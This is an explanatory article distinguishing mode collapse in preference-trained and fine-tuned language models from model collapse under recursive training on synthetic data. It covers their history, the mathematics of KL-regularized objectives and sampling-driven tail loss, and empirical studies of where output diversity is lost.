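# Mode collapse and model collapse: how preference training and recursive training narrow language models

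## What the two terms mean and how they are confused

In both mode collapse and model collapse, the output of generative models (programs that produce text or images resembling their training data) becomes less varied. In a language model, mode collapse happens in the last stages of training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and its answers concentrate on a few typical ones. Model collapse happens over a succession of models, each trained on data that earlier ones generated, and rare content disappears first. The names differ by one letter, and the phenomena overlap enough that even careful researchers sometimes use one name for a case of the other.

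Suppose somebody asks a language model to suggest a name for a cat, a question with thousands of good answers. The model computes a probability for each possible reply, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws a reply at random according to those probabilities. Luna might get 6%, Milo 5% and Oliver 4%, while several thousand odder names, such as Gasket, each get a tiny fraction of a percent but together make up more than half of the probability. Luna and the other peaks are the modes of this distribution, and the individually rare names are its tail. Entropy, the sum of −p log p over all the answers, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability.

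A model with a spread like that is probably a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so its distribution of cat names roughly matches the one in that text. Post-training comes next and usually includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. It often also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on those predictions. If Luna's share is 80% after post-training, the model has undergone mode collapse.

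A model can also lose names without any post-training. Somebody asks the base model for 10,000 names and trains a new model on the list. The list is synthetic data, which means training data that a model produced. If the base model gave Gasket a probability of one in 20,000, the name is more likely than not to be missing from the list, and the new model then has no way of learning it. More names disappear each time the procedure is repeated with the newest model, and this progressive loss is called model collapse.

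### Where "mode collapse" comes from

The older term, mode collapse, comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random input into images and is trained to fool a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) defines mode collapse as the generator covering only a few modes of the data and missing many others that appear in the training set. One convincing sort of image can fool the discriminator for a while. *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes how the generator switches to another mode once the discriminator learns to reject that image. In complete mode collapse, every input yields the same output, which *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) considers uncommon in practice. More often, a large share of the images have the same colour or texture.

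In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a forum post written at the AI company Conjecture, applied the term to the behaviour of a language model, text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models. Asked "are bugs real?" repeatedly, the model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, with many individual tokens at probabilities above 99%. Replies from davinci, an older OpenAI base model, varied much more. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci came fairly close to an even spread, with a slight lean towards 42. The tuned model strongly favoured 97, and its top choice had a probability between about 10% and 70%, depending on the prompt. Putting 70% on one integer and sharing the rest evenly reduces the entropy from about 6.7 bits, for an even spread over all 101 integers, to about 2.9 bits.

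To test whether the tuned model merely behaves like a base model at low temperature, janus raised the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when low and flattens them when high. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the stock answer. Even with a new sentence inserted halfway through, about people who naively mistake shadows for substance, the model ended with the same sentence, word for word. Some prompts restored variety, notably one that imitated a Python interpreter generating the number.

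The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF", but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, on 19 November 2022. In the months before, janus had attributed the model's oddities to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. OpenAI's model index at the time listed the training method as "FeedME", which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same description and identifies the next model, text-davinci-003, as the one that used RLHF.

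This did not fully rule out RLHF as a cause. According to a commenter on the correction, Jan Leike of OpenAI had said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, so fine-tuning may have copied a habit that RLHF created. A follow-up from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that the preference for 97 did not reappear in text-davinci-003 and that the base model did not reliably have the higher entropy across four prompts. A commenter objected that next-token entropy is the wrong measure, citing an OpenAI model that had been overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories all ended up at a wedding party, even though each word might vary as much as ever. The follow-up's author agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure and denied having meant that the original observations were mistaken.

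A handful of prompts is weak evidence either way. But the best-known early example of mode collapse in a language model came from supervised fine-tuning, which is a good reason to define the term by post-training in general rather than by RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, defines it this way, naming both RLHF and instruction-tuning as causes.

### Where "model collapse" comes from

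The current sense of "model collapse" dates from a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*. The revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), appeared in *Nature* a year later. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process over generations of models, in which the output of one generation pollutes the training set of the next. The paper distinguishes early model collapse, in which the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution, from late model collapse, in which it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variance.

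They trace the process to three kinds of error that compound from one generation to the next. The main one is statistical. A finite sample can miss parts of the true distribution, and the next model can't learn what the sample missed. This error disappears as the sample grows towards infinity, but the other two can remain. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data that form two, and the training procedure may introduce a bias.

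| | Mode collapse (language models) | Model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Post-training that favours certain answers | Training on the output of earlier models |
| Models involved | One, compared with its base model | A succession |
| Needs finite samples? | No | For the main error, yes; the other two can occur without |
| Lost first | Alternatives to the favoured answers, common ones included | The tail |
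| Does quality fall too? | Not necessarily; single answers may improve | Usually, as errors pile up |
| Remedy acts on | The training objective, the preference data or the prompt | The training data, above all by keeping real data in it |

The word "mode" is misleading in the row on what disappears first, because a collapsing model doesn't necessarily settle on its base model's most likely output. Post-training can create a new peak where the base model had none. In the random-number tests, janus found that the tuned model's order of preference was mostly unrelated to davinci's. (davinci was probably not the tuned model's actual base, but the likelier candidate, code-davinci-002, made predictions much like davinci's.)

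### How the terms run together

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 publications on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions in use. Several refer to population risk, a model's expected error over the whole distribution of real data. Model collapse, on these definitions, is:

- a catastrophic rise in population risk, with "catastrophic" often left undefined;
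- any rise in population risk at all, compared with training on real data alone;
- population risk that grows without bound from one generation to the next;
- variance that shrinks towards zero;
- a change in the scaling law, the rule by which performance improves with more data;
- the disappearance of modes of the real data, or the blurring of one mode into another, "sometimes called 'Mode Collapse'";
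- the disappearance of the tail, which some call coverage collapse;
- the appearance of hallucinated data, which the real distribution does not contain.

The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions and not under another. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on faces, adding its own output to the training set each time. The error had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, cited the same figure as evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising. Rylan Schaeffer is an author of both the 2024 paper and the 2025 survey of definitions, so the survey's account of this dispute comes from one of the parties. The account is still persuasive because nobody disputes the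 numbers.

One of the definitions of model collapse is also called mode collapse, and it comes from the founding preprint. In the wording quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, late-stage model collapse is when the model "entangles different modes of the original distributions". The formal definition in *Nature* drops that phrase, but elsewhere in the article Shumailov and colleagues describe a process that begins "to collapse into a single mode". The people who named model collapse therefore described its end state in the vocabulary of mode collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) later repeats the list of definitions, including the alternative name.

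This is defensible if "mode collapse" names an outcome, as it did in the GAN literature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list "modal collapse", meaning collapse to one or a few modes, as a phenomenon related to their own subject, unbounded test error. They also trained a series of variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, on pictures of faces, with each new model learning only from the last one's output. They describe the result as "complete mode collapse" in a caption, which is accurate because the faces had converged on a single mode. Model collapse is the process that led to this outcome. A reader who knows only the language-model sense of "mode collapse" would expect the experiment to involve preference training, which it did not.

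Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) use a similar hybrid, "rare-mode collapse", in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. The term describes the loss they found better than "loss of the tail" would, because a mode can be rare, forming a small separate peak far from the bulk of the data. In their experiment on pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds of recursive training. The most typical bags, however, had fallen to 57% of their original share, so counting bags would not have revealed the loss.

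Other uses are mistakes. The section on mode collapse in *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* introduces a figure as showing "the problem of model collapse". The slip was harmless in 2020, but anyone researching the term's history will now find it. Gomstyn and Jonker (2024), in *What is model collapse?*, an explainer for IBM, rightly separate the two phenomena but call mode collapse "specific to GAN models", nearly two years after people had begun applying the term to language models. PromptLayer's *Mode collapse (LLM)*, a software vendor's glossary entry, defines the term too broadly. It attributes mode collapse to aggressive fine-tuning or self-training, so its definition includes part of model collapse. Academic reviews do not always clear up the confusion. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish model collapse from four related ideas,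 such as catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones), but mode collapse is not one of them.

Some cases fit neither term neatly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. The first stage looks like mode collapse, since a reward favoured one kind of answer. The second stage, reusing model outputs as training data, is the loop that drives model collapse. But OpenAI reports an added habit and no loss of rare outputs.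 The case is therefore closest to the amplification of artifacts from earlier models, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues list separately among related phenomena.

### Rewriting by one fixed model

Text can also narrow with no training at all. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase the opening sentences of 450 documents 50 times in a row, with only the previous version as input. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, the chains of rephrasings soon fell into loops. One model went back and forth between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models drew tokens at random instead, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. Alternating between two prompts or two models added variety, but sentences still recurred.

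Repeated rewriting does not necessarily reduce diversity. Geng and colleagues model each rewriting as a step in a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Entropy is guaranteed not to decrease only if the probabilities of moving into each sentence sum to one, as the probabilities of moving out of it do. Language models generally do not meet this condition, so entropy can rise or fall depending on the model and the starting sentence. Longer starting sentences tended to yield more distinct versions, though the link was weak or absent for film scripts.

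Repeated rewriting does not change the model's weights. Starting again from the original sentence gives the same distribution of answers as before, including the rare ones, so the model itself has not collapsed. The rewriting contributes to model collapse only if someone trains another model on the results.

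## How preference training concentrates answers

In RLHF, a language model trains to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the same model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the p that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(p‖q).

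The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as p moves probability to answers that are rare under q. The number β sets the price of moving. A single distribution maximizes the whole expression:

p*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(p‖p*), and only the second term depends on p. That term is zero exactly when p equals p*. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty therefore amounts to copying p*, and the shape of p* decides how concentrated the answers become.

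Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Reference probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 bits |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.44 bits |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.86 bits |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻²² | under 0.001 bits |

A and B start with equal probability, and B's reward is only slightly lower. Yet at β = 0.1 B is already much less likely than A, and at β = 0.01 its probability is close to zero. The calculation uses exact rewards and probabilities, so this is where a single training run with unlimited data would end up. No answer's probability reaches exactly zero in this calculation. Sampling noise during reinforcement learning can remove more answers, but this kind of narrowing happens even without it.

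### Why the correct solution can be narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that loss of diversity is what this objective asks for, whichever algorithm does the optimizing. Their argument rests on the ratio between two answers, from which Z cancels:

p*(a)/p*(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. At β = 0.001, the paper's example of weak regularization, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. A learned reward only estimates what people like, so a gap that small may well be noise.

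If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is one and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. A correct solution that was a hundred times rarer than another remains a hundred times rarer at every β. "Collapse" slightly overstates this case, because the objective fails to widen the set of right answers but doesn't narrow it.

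Dymetman shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, as β shrinks towards zero, p* approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the ratios among the right ones intact. Reaching p* should therefore be fairly harmless, but a real network usually can't represent it exactly, and the closest distribution it can represent, by the objective's measure, may be very narrow. In a toy example with three right answers and two wrong ones, one model is right 93% of the time and keeps almost the ideal spread. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second model scores higher. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same right answer scores as well as one that gives all the right answers.

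Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy GX-Chen and colleagues propose, is based on the same ratio. Two good answers become equally likely if the rarer one gets an extra reward of β × log(q(common)/q(rare)). MARA takes a good answer with a high reference probability as an anchor and raises the rewards of other good answers to match. If A and C in the table both earned 1.0, then at β = 0.1 answer C would need about 0.07 more to become as likely as A. The new optimum spreads evenly over the good answers and stays close to the reference model where there are none. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, an even spread may discard useful information in the reference ratios, such as how often people really call a cat Luna.

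A more familiar proposal is to reverse the divergence. Minimizing KL(p‖target) tends to favour one peak of the target, whereas minimizing KL(target‖p) tends to cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this intuition does not apply to the penalty, because replacing KL(p‖q) with KL(q‖p) also changes the target, and the new target may be just as concentrated. Dymetman is more hopeful about using the reversed divergence in a different way, with the filtered reference model as a fixed target and a direct reward for covering it.

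### What the KL penalty does prevent

Practitioners often credit the penalty with the opposite effect. According to *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers training image generators, the penalty limits how much reward maximization can reduce entropy and so mitigates mode collapse. The formula partly supports this. For any β above zero, p* gives some probability to every answer that has some under the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy for the answers in the table would be to give answer A every time.

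Both sides can accept the row for β = 0.01 because they define collapse differently. If collapse means that answers disappear altogether, the penalty has prevented it, since B and C are still possible. GX-Chen and colleagues use the term to mean that nearly all the probability sits in one place, which is clearly the case here. The second meaning matters more to users, who would have to ask about 10²² times to see C. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a practical case in which models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, one option was favored over another by odds of over a million to one, which no temperature setting the API permits could even out.

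The literature is still somewhat inconsistent about the role of KL regularization. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the work of GX-Chen and colleagues among methods that counter collapse with KL constraints, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the KL-regularized objective itself specifies the collapsed answer.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

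In RLHF, the reward comes from people's preferences, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that those preferences lean towards typical text. They model the reward as true quality plus α × log q(y), so a positive α means that the more predictable of two equally good answers gets a higher reward. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the one with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was about 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case part of α reflects something that raters are right to reward.

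Put into the formula for the optimum, this reward raises q(y) to the power 1 + α/β. In the cat-name example, the base model was 1,200 times as likely to suggest Luna as Gasket. If both are equally good names and α equals β, the exponent is two and the ratio becomes 1.44 million to one. Ties in quality no longer leave the reference ratios alone, because familiarity breaks them. (The estimates of α don't plug straight into this sum. They refer to the average log-probability per token and to HelpSteer's own rating scale.)

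The bias would operate even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization, because it is in the data. But it can only exaggerate the reference model's existing favourites, so it doesn't explain new ones, such as the number 97 in janus's tests.

A better prompt can recover some of the lost variety. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a coffee joke gave the same one each time, about coffee getting mugged. When asked instead for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different jokes. In creative writing, this kind of prompt recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

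### Which stage loses the variety

In the early reference study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the supervised model and another 16 from the RLHF model. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but a third measure, based on how often the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial experiments on instruction following also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long answers.

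When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL coefficient β, the summaries of each post became less diverse. This seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts that at the optimum, p*, a large enough β restores the reference model with all its variety. Either they did not raise β far enough or, more likely, training stopped short of the optimum. In any case, training moves the model toward p* but does not necessarily reach it.

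Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so their main result can't show what supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could go further back because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, had released checkpoints from every stage. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers per prompt and measuring how far apart the answers were in meaning. Olmo 3's Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and its Instruct version, which answers directly, both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF but learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The RL-Zero versions skipped supervised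 fine-tuning and DPO.

| Change, as % of the base model's diversity | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The largest single loss of variety came from imitation, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the Think version's training data, about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two other models. This left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct row is harder to interpret because that version started from the narrowed Think model and regained some variety from a broader mix of examples before DPO reduced it again.

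Olmo's reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty, so the table is not evidence that the KL-penalized objective preserves variety. RL-Zero's variety also came with much lower accuracy. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Whether diversity appears to rise or fall also depends on how it is measured. On a story-writing task, Think's wording became far more varied than the base model's while its stories became more alike in meaning, so a count of distinct phrases would have shown a gain in diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes the diversity of next-token predictions from that of whole outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

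In other experiments, preference training reduced diversity. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, until 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark produced answers that all meant the same thing. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if diversity falls, in each pipeline, at whichever stage first applies narrow data or a sharp reward to a model whose answers are still varied.

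### When imitation does the narrowing

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and often no KL penalty. It narrows a model more simply, by teaching it to vary only as much as its training examples do. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), models from two families wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but their instruction-tuned versions wrote less varied ones as size increased. Asking for several stories at once increased the variety but did not close the gap with the base models.

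Released chat models have usually had some preference training too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence. A model's stories became less diverse as it was trained on more fine-tuning examples and as it fitted them more closely. Larger models fit the examples more closely, which would explain why they lose more diversity.

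Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that training a narrow model on broad examples broadens its answers. They divided the chance that two independent answers from the model match by the same chance for two people. A ratio of two means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. They gave four small instruction-tuned models questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a demographic group to answer for. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 real survey answers, all four were within 10% of one on every survey.

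The fourth model started close to the human level. A small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, raising its ratio on one survey to 2.22, before more data corrected it. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs were in structure. Two of the models began with more variety than human programmers, and fine-tuning improved them by reducing that variety towards the human level.

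Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's matching probability and the target's can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. A model that fits its target closely enough must therefore be about as diverse as the target, so it will be narrow if the target is narrow. The bound doesn't cover the effects of a later round of preference training.

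### When narrowing helps

Much of post-training is meant to make bad answers rare, so some loss of diversity is intended. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On maths problems, around 60% remained. On one set of programming problems, under 10% remained, which suggests that training had mostly removed mistakes. However, when the researchers looked more closely at the code, they found that Think's correct programs had rather similar structures.

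Narrowing among correct answers can be a problem even when accuracy is high. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on grade-school maths by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since 16 nearly identical answers hold little more information than one. This hardly mattered because Think was already so accurate, but it would matter on harder problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. In story writing, another language model rated the Think and Instruct stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Somebody who wants one story benefits from this change, but a magazine that would receive thousands is worse off.

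A narrow default can still be useful on questions where people reasonably disagree, provided the user can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether such overrides still work after post-training. They trained three models towards one side of each of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, with separate runs for each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models, and DPO and RLHF on one model each. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon favoured the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt was neutral, an effect the paper calls default collapse.

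With more training, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. This happened under all three methods, and under RLHF and DPO it was worse with a weaker KL penalty. Most often, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the view the prompt asked for. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary post-training may do less damage.

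Dierking and colleagues then took versions of Llama 3.1 that had almost entirely lost this ability and trained them briefly to identify which answer matched which view. The models' success at following instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and they largely kept their trained default. The prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery. Still, the result suggests that developers can give a model a firm default while leaving it able to give other answers.

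## How repeated sampling removes the tails

Rewards, raters and narrow sets of examples all push a model towards particular answers. Recursive training can narrow a model even without these influences, because finite samples miss rare cases by chance.

The theory is simplest in the replace setting, where each model trains only on text from the model before it. Shumailov and colleagues start from a more general mixture, in which α is the share of data from the newest model, β the share from the previous generation's data and γ the share of original data. Their proofs set β and γ to zero. (The article first gave the condition as α = γ = 0, which would have left out the new model's output, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed this in an *Author Correction*.) Setting β and γ to zero matters because Borkar (2025) shows in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*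 that the long-run behaviour is different if any outside source, however minor, also contributes samples.

Shumailov and colleagues describe three sources of error. Sampling error recurs in every generation, whereas a model's inability to represent the data adds error only at the start. Once a model has fitted a single bell curve to data with two humps, later generations only have to fit a bell curve to data from a bell curve. A biased training procedure can keep adding error. In their supplement, they show that an estimator biased towards smooth curves smooths the previous generation's curve again each time, even with unlimited samples, so fine detail fades. More flexible models may not solve the problem, because they can also fit the random quirks of a sample more closely.

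### Losing outcomes by chance

Suppose a model gives each outcome a probability equal to its share of the training data. Sampling is then the only source of error. An outcome with probability q is missing from a sample of M outcomes with probability (1 − q)^M. For q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, this is about 37%. If the original model gave 500 cat names a probability of 0.001 each, about 184 of them would be missing from a list of 1,000. A model trained on that list would give the missing names a probability of zero, so no later list could contain them.

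This procedure does not favour common names. A name with a share of 0.1% appears once on average in the new list, so its expected share is still 0.1%. The names that survive appear about 1.6 times each on average, which makes up for the ones that vanish. But a name that falls to zero cannot return, while one that rises to three appearances can still fall again.

Eventually only one name is left, and each name's chance of being that one equals its starting share. A name that starts with a 0.1% share therefore has a 99.9% chance of disappearing, and even a name that starts with 60% has a 40% chance. Population geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, to explain how gene variants vanish from small populations without natural selection.

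Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out the pace of this loss in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. If an outcome occurs c times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − exp(−c × g_k), and for rare outcomes this bound is nearly exact. The factor g_k starts at 1 and then lies between 1/k and 3/k. For a large sample, the formula gives these chances of survival:

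| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

The time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred. For a fairly common word, the chance of survival falls to 50% after a number of generations a little under three times its number of occurrences. Suresh and colleagues also ran the process on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, generating a million tokens per generation. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Their bounds on the surviving vocabulary agreed well with the results, although they proved the bounds only for models that treat each word separately.

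A word that makes up a given share of the text is less likely to vanish when the sample is larger, because it occurs more often. But a word that occurs only once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, even in a large sample. Such words make up a large part of the vocabulary in most collections of text.

Unlike a counting model, a neural network gives some probability to sentences it has never seen, so a lost phrase can come back, especially if the network learned it in pretraining. The calculation is better at explaining why rare outcomes tend to disappear than at predicting which ones a real model will lose.

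### How long total collapse takes

Schaeffer and colleagues object that discussions of model collapse often leave out the timescale. They say that in the counting model, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution. Public text amounts to about a quadrillion tokens, so by their reasoning developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

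The entropy factor works for two outcomes but can't hold for very many. Every item in a list copies an item in the previous list, and all M items descend from a single item roughly 2M generations earlier, on average. Total collapse therefore can't take much longer than 2M generations, however varied the first list was. Suresh and colleagues likewise estimate that total collapse takes on the order of a million generations for their samples of a million tokens.

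With a quadrillion tokens, 2M is still an unrealistically large number of models, so the practical conclusion of Schaeffer and colleagues still holds after the correction. But that conclusion concerns only the final state. The rarest outcomes begin to disappear in the first generation, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some loss of real tail data.

### Shrinking and drifting bell curves

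For continuous data, Shumailov and colleagues analyse a Gaussian, or bell curve, in any number of dimensions. Each generation draws a fixed number of points from the current curve, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ (the spread in every direction), and uses these to define the next curve. If D₀ is the original distribution, the theorem states that as the number of generations n grows,

Σₙ → 0 with probability one, and E[W₂²(N(μₙ, Σₙ), D₀)] → ∞.

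The curve narrows to a single point, and its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. This distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two one-dimensional bell curves, its square is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

The distribution narrows even though the estimate of the variance is unbiased. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but repeated multiplication still tends to shrink it. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. The average stays constant because a few runs grow very wide by chance, much as a few names that happen to spread make up for the lost ones. The narrowing is slow, and with 100 points per generation, the standard deviation typically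 takes around 140 generations to halve.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the shrinking variance does not cause the distance to diverge. The mean does, because it takes a random step in every generation. They are right, and the proof in the supplement by Shumailov and colleagues in fact uses only the mean for this part of the theorem. (Schaeffer and colleagues write that the contribution from the spread goes to zero. In a typical run it settles at the original variance, but it stays bounded, which is all their argument needs.)

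In any one run, however, the mean's steps get smaller as the curve narrows, and Suresh and colleagues prove that the mean settles at a finite value. The expected distance from the true mean diverges because of rare runs in which the curve widens and the steps grow. A typical run ends as a spike that misses the true mean, usually by no more than a few of the original standard deviations.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, concludes that drift in the mean and contraction in the variance contribute equally to the total loss of information. This is compatible with the objection, because the two results concern different quantities. In the early generations, drift in the mean accounts for two thirds of the expected squared Wasserstein distance. For a one-dimensional bell curve, drift and contraction contribute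 equally to the KL divergence, each adding about 1/(2M) per generation. The equal split explains why the paper finds that information disappears twice as fast when a model has to estimate the variance as when the variance is known. The paper also proves that no estimator can fundamentally improve on this rate without outside help.

### What happened to a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on text by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on this generated text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning the first model on the real articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34.

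When the researchers kept no real data, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. (The article gives the starting point as 34 elsewhere and doesn't explain the difference.) Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same curves as rising, falling partway back, and then levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, which counts as collapse under only some of the eight definitions. In the article's second set of runs, every generation received a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. Those runs also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

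The experiment is also an imperfect test of the sampling theory, because the models generated text by five-way beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and drops the rest, so it favours likely text in every generation. The expected share of rare phrases would therefore fall even with an infinite dataset, whereas it stays constant in the counting model.

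The researchers then scored each generation's text with the first model. As expected, later generations produced more text to which that model assigned high probability, but they also produced a longer tail of very improbable text. Given a passage about church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture, while the generation 9 model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

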